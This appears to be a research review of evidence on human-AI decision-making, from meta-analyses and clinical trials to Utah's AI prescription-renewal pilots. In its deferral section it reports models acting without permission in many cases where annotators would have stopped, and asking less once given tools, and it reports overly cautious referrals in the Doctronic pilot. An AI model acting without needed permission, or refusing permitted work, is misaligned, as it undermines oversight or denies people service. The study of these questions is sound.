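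Most studies don't test the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 came with a result for the model alone. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to leave this test out. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the clinic only needs to know whether the model helps her. But such a study can't show that the doctor should stay in the decision, because it has no results for the model without her.

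Other studies compare people and models without testing them together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three standard psychological tests of decision-making to 360 people and to five models from 2024 and early 2025. Most of the models outscored the people, but they behaved differently. In a betting game, people staked more as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the odds. Only a test of people and models working together could show whether such different decision-makers would correct each other's mistakes or hinder each other.

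### The average result in 2024 and 2026

The 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All had three arms, and most used older, non-generative AI. It expresses each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. This puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The 2026 update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis.

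| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents carried out nearly all of the 2026 analysis. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the papers and extracted the figures, and a Claude model from Anthropic rechecked samples of 30 papers. The checks were small, so some errors probably remain. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to people and AI working together, because the higher of two measured averages is more likely to have been raised by chance.

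The averages combine two opposite results. In the 2024 data, when people were better than the AI alone, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. They did not test this directly, and other mistakes, such as counting shared evidence twice, would also produce losses. If this pattern still holds, adding a person will lower the score on more tasks as models improve.

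The results also depended on the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). The pair did somewhat better than either alone on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (+0.19). The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. A renewal is a decision task, and drafting the letter to the patient is a creation task.

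One possible reason is that creation tasks split more naturally into parts. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to each in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work, compared with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

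### Physicians with and without a model

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, either with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Experts scored their reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

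The physicians gained little from using a language model that scored far higher than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a more structured method with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then wrote a synthesis listing where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians were right 75% of the time with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their view before seeing the model's, and 85% when the model went first. Neither assisted group beat the model alone, which scored 90%, though the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. With a model this accurate, people's usual tendency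 to favour a suggestion they see first may do little harm.

The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the structured method may not have caused the larger gain in the second. Results also vary with the question. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may account for part of the gain, and a clinician with 24 seconds for each renewal would not have it.

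The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians who received model advice did better overall than those who did not. But the model's standard output raised accuracy by only 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, and either difference could be due to chance.

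Most of these trials used written cases, which put the clinician at a disadvantage. The text contains everything needed for the answer, so she knows nothing about the patient that the model doesn't have. The trials are good evidence that models read and weigh a case well, but much weaker evidence that a clinic would lose nothing by removing the clinician.

### An experiment in which people improved on the model

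Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that people can improve on a model that outperforms them. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants chose how much of a simulated product to order in each period. They lost sales if they ordered too little and ran up storage costs if they ordered too much. A standard formula gave a recommended amount, which in some arrangements a language model adjusted using the product description and the calendar. Each participant played one game in each of three modes.

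| Arrangement | Who sets the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula and model, no person | Model | 0.482 |
| Mode A: person sees the formula's suggestion | Person | 0.466 |
| Mode B: person sees the model's suggestion and reasoning | Person | 0.534 |
| Mode C: person can give the model guidance every four periods | Model | 0.464 |

On a normalised measure of profit, people who made each decision with the model's advice scored about 11% higher than the model alone. People who could only guide the model every few periods did no better than it did alone. Baek and colleagues found that people stepped in when the model got the situation wrong, for instance by failing to detect that a shipment had been lost. Someone who checks in every four periods may learn of a lost shipment too late.

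Average scores could rise without any true complementarity if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues could not check this person by person, but they proved that the two groups' scores set a minimum on the share of people who benefit from complementarity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model alone scores 48, that 60% of people with the model score above 50, and that only 20% of people without it do. Even if that 20% would all have been among the 60%, the other 40% scored higher with the model than either they or the model would have alone. In the real data, this minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

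There are two reasons not to expect the same result at the clinic. First, the players saw the outcome of each order before placing the next, so they could learn when to distrust the model, whereas a clinician may never hear how a renewal turned out. Second, the models were of modest ability. The accompanying benchmark used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, all smaller models from the second half of 2025, and a stronger model might notice the lost shipments itself. The experiment also had no group working without aid, since even the people in mode A saw the formula's suggestion.

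### Comparing models with judges

Legal cases seldom have a known correct answer, so experimenters often study what influences a decision instead of whether it is right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern.

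The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a later lecture in which Posner presented a series of these experiments. He contrasts "formalist" judges, who follow legal rules strictly, with "realist" ones, who also consider fairness or sympathy. Legal theorists have long disagreed about which kind is better, and the experiments cannot settle the question. Someone who thinks a defendant's charm should never affect an appeal will prefer GPT-4o, while someone who thinks judges should soften a rule when it produces a harsh result will prefer the human judges.

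*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) found that a rule's purpose, as well as its text, affects how models apply it, so the label "formalist" is misleading if it suggests that they ignore purpose. One of the paper's cases is a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates only the text of the ban, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet violates only its purpose. In the first experiment, both text and purpose affected the answers of 115 people and of four models from 2024, even in cases written after the models' training data ended. The pattern held in later experiments, which brought the total to 13 models.

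The models' answers also varied less than people's. GPT-4o's answers to the same case had about half the spread of the human ones, even after the researchers adjusted its settings to match people as closely as possible. Two litigants with the same case would therefore be more likely to get the same ruling from a model than from two judges. But if the model is wrong about a type of case, it will tend to be wrong for everyone who brings that type of case.

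An official examination provides a more independent standard. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. All three did well enough on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but the examining committee failed their written judgments for faults such as citing the wrong provisions and arguing weakly. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well pass. Karp and colleagues also had language models mark the judgments. Their marks often differed from the committee's, so a model is a poor substitute for an independent standard in this field.

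*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with working judges. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts to one of three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training tailored to it, the second received the assistant with general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges with tailored training were more likely to adopt the assistant and used it more. The experiment can show how a national court system takes up such a tool, but not what would happen if the model decided the cases, because judges made the decisions in all three groups.

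### Forecasts and research proposals

Forecasts can be judged unusually well, because the event later happens or does not. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is so small relative to the variation between questions that chance could easily have produced it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark, which compares models with forecasters who have outstanding records.

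Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An organisation that replaced a forecasting team with a randomly chosen bot would probably do worse than the headline results suggest.

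People who forecast without AI are also becoming hard to find. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. The professionals' score may therefore partly measure people working with models. The forecaster still thinks models have weaker judgement than people but says they make up for it with thoroughness. A model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and one agent read election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

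Models do much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, but even the top of that range is below the human estimate.

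Baig and colleagues used researchers' expert opinion as the standard. These researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. This makes the standard consistent, but the researchers could still be consistently wrong about which project would succeed. A model's disagreement with them may therefore reflect poor judgement or different, occasionally better, ideas.

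*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem because it scored research decisions by their results. Models and 24 human experts chose experiments and drew conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, matched the best expert attempt on each task with less than half the computing time for experiments (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each task came with a fixed problem, so the benchmark did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

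These results suggest that models do best when the goal is fixed and outcomes show who was right. Models agree least with experienced people when choosing between proposals, which involves deciding which goals matter. The clinic makes both kinds of decision. Whether the kidney test predicts harm is a question of fact, but how much inconvenience to impose on a patient to avoid a small risk depends on what people value.

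### Whether people catch the model's errors

Clinics that keep a person in the process usually hope that the person will notice when the model is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, people must notice for themselves that an output is wrong. In synergy, the highest level, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

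The hotel and bird experiments show how much these levels can differ. If each person started from the AI's answer and then kept or changed it, people's changes corrected 17 more answers in every 100 than they spoiled for the bird photographs, but spoiled 4 more in every 100 than they corrected for the hotel reviews. Some of the people judging hotel reviews must have caught real errors, but they also overruled correct answers.

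People often rely on unreliable signs to judge whether an answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced software developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. A model can produce fluent prose, citations and a sensible plan for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

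The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. A Stanford analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) may reconcile the two. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check. For example, a clinician can quickly check "potassium 5.9 on 3 March" by opening the test result, but checking three paragraphs on the patient's overall risk would take her longer than making her own decision.

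Experiments can measure error-catching directly by including known mistakes, which agreement rates such as those from Utah's renewal pilots cannot do.

### How reliance changes with use

Most experiments last an hour or a few weeks, but a clinician might use the same model for years. Spatola summarises his own experiments, in which people came, over time, to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to spot even obvious errors. His article supports the direction of the change, but it gives no effect sizes to show how large the change was.

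Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They propose measuring several effects separately. The *immediate effect* is what happens when someone receives help for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the difference between having had help all along and receiving it for the first time today. Added together, they give the *global effect*:

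global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The *skilling effect* is the difference that remains after the help is withdrawn, compared with never having had it. These invented figures show what the four could look like at the clinic after six months.

| Clinicians' history with the model | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Received it today for the first time | 88% |
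| Have had it for six months | 83% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 76% |

The immediate effect is +8 points and habituation is −5, so the global effect is +3. The skilling effect is −4, so these clinicians would do worse during an outage than colleagues who had never used the model. A one-day trial would have measured only the 8-point gain.

In a common trial design, a clinician sees the model's advice on some cases but not on others. The cases without advice don't reliably show how she performs alone, because by then she has grown used to the model. Wang and Baiocchi propose having some clinicians use the model throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. Their analysis assumes an algorithm that stays the same and recommends a single decision. But vendors often update language models during a trial, so a change in performance could come from the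 model or from the person using it.

### Whether models know when to ask

If people miss errors and their vigilance fades, the model could help by sending them the cases that need a person. To do this, it must detect when it lacks permission to act and when it is likely to be wrong.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested the first ability in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all from 2026. In each of 156 short scenarios, the model could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In one scenario, the task is to clean up generated files in a user's downloads folder. The model can reasonably move an image to the trash, from which the user can restore it, but it probably needs permission to delete the image permanently.

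Pochampally tested three models with written rules that determined the answer, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Without such rules, the ten models tested agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Their most serious mistake was to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where the annotators would have stopped. The annotators were computer science students and often disagreed with each other, so a perfect score was not realistic.

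Agreement with the annotators was also a poor measure of whether a model responds to the facts that should affect its decision. Pochampally wrote a simple program that looked for phrases suggesting risk or missing information, and it agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. He then tested it on 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action. The program changed its answer in only 9 pairs (19%), while the models' tendency to act shifted in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of the pairs. A clinic that checked only how often a model referred the same cases as its staff could therefore end up preferring the program.

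The models were also more cautious when judging an action than when carrying out a task. When Pochampally described a proposed action and asked whether to proceed, models often chose to ask the user first. When he gave them tools and the same task, every model asked less often, and in one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because a model with tools could choose a safer action than the proposed one. Even so, to learn how often a model will refer patients, the clinic would have to watch it process renewals in a safe test environment rather than ask it which patients it would refer.

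The wording of the question could also have a large effect. When the same decision was presented in five equivalent ways, how often the model chose to act varied by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. A deferral rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold if the instructions are reworded.

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) study the second ability, recognising likely mistakes. They gave models questions to answer either unaided or by calling a tool. Just before a model finished its reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let it continue. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in behaviour came from that sentence.

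In nine small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, the doubtful sentence led to more requests for help than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted by 53 to 70 points. Deferral improves when a model asks for help more often on questions it gets wrong alone and less often on those it gets right. Only 42% of the changes in the nine models were in that direction, 2 points more than if the same number of changes had fallen on questions at random.

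The models asked a software tool for help rather than a person, and Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the sentences instead of using each model's estimate of its confidence. A model with a good internal estimate might defer better, and the study did not include the largest commercial models. But for models like those tested, telling the system to be more doubtful would make it pass more renewals to the clinician, and those renewals would not be much more likely to be ones it would get wrong.

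## Records of systems that already decide or draft decisions

Records of working systems cover the people who actually come to them, rather than the cases researchers choose for experiments, but they seldom include a comparison group. Utah has published a good deal about one such system, a service from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions much as the clinic's model would.

### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

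Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In January, a pilot began in which Doctronic's AI system takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI system a legal role in these decisions. The pilot's legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For 12 months, the state promises not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against the service. It also excuses the system from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. Data protection law still applies, patients keep their right to sue, and either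 the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

A patient pays $4, proves his identity and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether he has had the blood tests his medicine requires. If his answers fit the guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes him to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

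The drug list has 192 entries, from melatonin and vitamin E to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It includes lisinopril and amlodipine, two common blood-pressure medicines, so the man from the clinic could probably have used the service.

### What the system cannot see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (May 2026) wrote a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' health records. A full record can contain kidney results, blood-pressure trends, diagnoses that the patient forgets to mention and hospital notes showing that someone stopped the medicine. Surescripts mostly shows what pharmacies dispensed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine on this point: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic's system can ask the man whether he had his kidney test,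 but without his record it has to rely on him for the result.

The office's main defence was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude many of the people the service could help most. The office therefore recommended a less strict rule, under which Doctronic would have to suggest that patients share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who declined both for a reason.

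Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. It says that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the blood-pressure medicine chlorthalidone. The same memorandum calls for current laboratory values before the system renews either blood thinner, and for a blood test soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone. The office also counts a physician's check of each renewal as a safeguard, but this check lasts only for the pilot's first phase.

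The office concedes that the comparison with ordinary care also has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember him, whereas Doctronic's system has only a text conversation. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, because a dose that suited him two years ago may no longer suit his kidneys.

### The three phases and the licensing board

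Under the agreement, the service moves through three of the arrangements described for the clinic. In phase one, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends renewals itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of the thresholds differ. The agreement sets phase one at 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic reports that these numbers apply to each group of medicines. If these groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians would check up to 2,250 requests in advance instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only a 10% sample in phase two, so review in that phase may be lighter than the agreement suggests.

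The latest confirmed status comes from Fierce Healthcare, which found the pilot still in phase one about seven months after the launch. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The published results therefore describe a system that assists a physician, who approves each order, despite headlines about a machine that prescribes.

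Members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme from the news. In April, 11 of the 14 signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and said it should have deliberated in a public meeting instead of sending a private letter.

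This answered the objection to phase one but not to phases two and three, the phases that worried the board. The dispute still led the AI office to set up a joint working group with the board, and its May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before the system renews a blood thinner. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service denying liability for malpractice, and to stop applying a damages cap (the greater of $200 or six months of fees) to renewal decisions.

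The state has since drafted a law that draws the line roughly where the board did. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the AI office posted on 24 November. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient, with the authority to reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time or information to judge the case would not count. Under this definition, only phase one of the Doctronic pilot could qualify, and only if reviewers have enough time and information. The later phases could run only under a special agreement with the state, like the one Doctronic has now.

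### The first five months

The state published results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed those, and at least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about two in the original 100 requests that neither accepted.

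The 97% agreement rate includes second opinions, which physicians sought only when the first reviewer had disagreed with the system, so this step could raise the rate but never lower it. If second reviewers had also read the 66 accepted renewals, they might have questioned some of them. But the second physician sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputes. Doctors evidently disagree with each other about renewals, so even a perfect system would not reach 100% agreement.

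Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. If the man forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the system and both physicians could all wrongly approve his tablets. In Amin and colleagues' terms, a reviewer who sees only the system's notes has complete information overlap with it. She can correct how it weighed the facts but has no other facts to add.

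The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance, and this may have influenced their decisions on close calls even if they judged honestly. The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Neither review has a comparison group in which physicians handle renewals without the system, so the figures can't show whether the system has made patients safer.

Nonalgorithmic reports later figures for January to September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most, which limits how much work it can have saved. This seems inconsistent with the earlier 72% recommendation rate, but that rate may cover only requests that reached a decision, while the total may include requests from people whose medicine was not on the list or who gave up.

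In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If they reviewed all of the completed renewals, this is slightly more than 2%. The company reports no adverse events, which is consistent with these concerns because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes anything. The absence of harm then reflects the combined work of the system and the physicians, so it is weak evidence about phase two, when the system will send renewals without them.

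Physicians considered 31% of the system's referrals "overly cautious", or about 9 of every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. An unnecessary referral takes a physician a few minutes, while a missed one could put a patient in hospital. Tuning would also weaken the existing evidence, since the physicians reviewed a more cautious system than the one patients would then use. TechTarget cites a related warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may change a tool considerably after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

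There was little evidence on prescription renewals before the launch. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But urgent-care patients have new complaints, whereas the risk in a renewal comes from what has changed since the last prescription. The state also lacked robust evidence of benefits. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentioned only anecdotal reports of round-the-clock access, support in several languages and more thorough history-taking, because most measurements of benefit were scheduled for later phases.

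### Nolla Health's new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, combines the score with a medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Unlike Doctronic's system, which renews what a clinician has already chosen, Nolla's has no earlier decision to rely on. However, its drugs are less dangerous than those Doctronic renews, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

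| Stage | Doctronic, under its agreement | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if its prescriptions agree with the reviewing physician's decision at least 95% of the time and the app never misses a "hard stop", a reason why a patient should not have the drug. Two physicians check each prescription in the first stage. Nolla also met the licensing board before it received approval, and a physician selected by the board will oversee the reviews. These steps address complaints that the state bypassed the board in Doctronic's case and that Doctronic checked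 its own work.

Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, even in the later stages when no clinician has seen it. Pharmacists can also see that an AI initiated the prescription. They can call the named clinician, but that clinician may know nothing about the patient.

Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will handle refills much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements with its two big health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. An Intermountain executive expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. If he is right, patients without access to AI renewals will sometimes face a long wait or get no renewal, so a fair comparison would have to include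 the harm from missed medicines.

### How much a clean record rules out

If physicians check Doctronic's first 250 patients and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If the system makes a serious error in a share r of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

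| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that a system with 1 serious error in 200 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost none |

A rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often clinicians make such errors when they renew prescriptions, and the AI office reported in its memorandum that it had found little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. The table also shows that if physicians check all of the next 1,000 patients in phase two and find no serious errors, they can rule out rates above 0.3%. If they check a 10% sample, or 100 cases, and find none, they can rule out only rates above 3%.

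These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers recognise every serious error, that the company doesn't change the system in the meantime, and that later patients resemble the early ones. Early users chose to try an AI service, so they may differ from the people who come later. The cases also have to cover the range of medicines, but 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average only 1.3 per drug. Since some drugs are far more common than others, many would probably not appear at all. The stricter rule that Nonalgorithmic describes, with 250 requests in each group, deals with part of this problem.

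Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is weaker than it sounds, because only patients who have a hard stop can test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients have one and the app catches all 10, the record would still be consistent with an app that misses up to 26% of hard stops. The state could learn more by adding invented patients with known hard stops, just as a clinic could slip faulty drafts into a reviewer's queue.

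The agreement requirement is also imprecise with so few cases. A system that agrees with physicians 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of agreeing on at least 95 of the first 100 cases. Every disagreement also counts equally in a single percentage, whether the system chose a slightly stronger cream than the physician would or prescribed one that the patient must not use. This is presumably why Utah added the rule on hard stops.

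Monthly sampling can take several months to pick up serious errors. If a system handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 10 seriously wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Over six months, even 5% samples would very probably include at least one, but by then about 60 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal.

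### The AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. At first it handled only construction disputes decided on documents, without a hearing, and both sides had to opt in.

The model reads the submissions and summarises each side's claims and evidence. The parties can check and correct this summary. The model then analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award, which makes this "required approval" in the clinic's terms.

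The parties check the summary, a safeguard that the clinic's arrangement lacks. A builder knows which invoice matters to his case and has good reason to complain if the summary omits it, and the owner has the same reason to complain if it omits her evidence. Limiting the case to documents also helps, because the model and the arbitrator can both see everything on which the award may rest, and there is no equivalent of the clinician's unrecorded reading.

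As with the clinic's renewals, finding that arbitrators rarely change the drafts would not show whether they review them carefully. The association could test this by having some arbitrators decide a case before seeing the draft and comparing their awards with those of colleagues who saw the draft first.

The association promotes the service as faster and cheaper than ordinary arbitration. Much of the saving has to come from the human arbitrator spending less time, so it depends on how thoroughly the arbitrator rereads the file. Quality is harder to measure. The developers drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards, which can teach a model to decide as arbitrators have decided. If arbitrators have tended to undervalue a certain kind of claim, a model that learned from their awards may do the same, and reviewers from the same profession may not notice.

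### AI-led job interviews

Unlike the Utah pilots, the hiring field trial in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) had a comparison group. The trial randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

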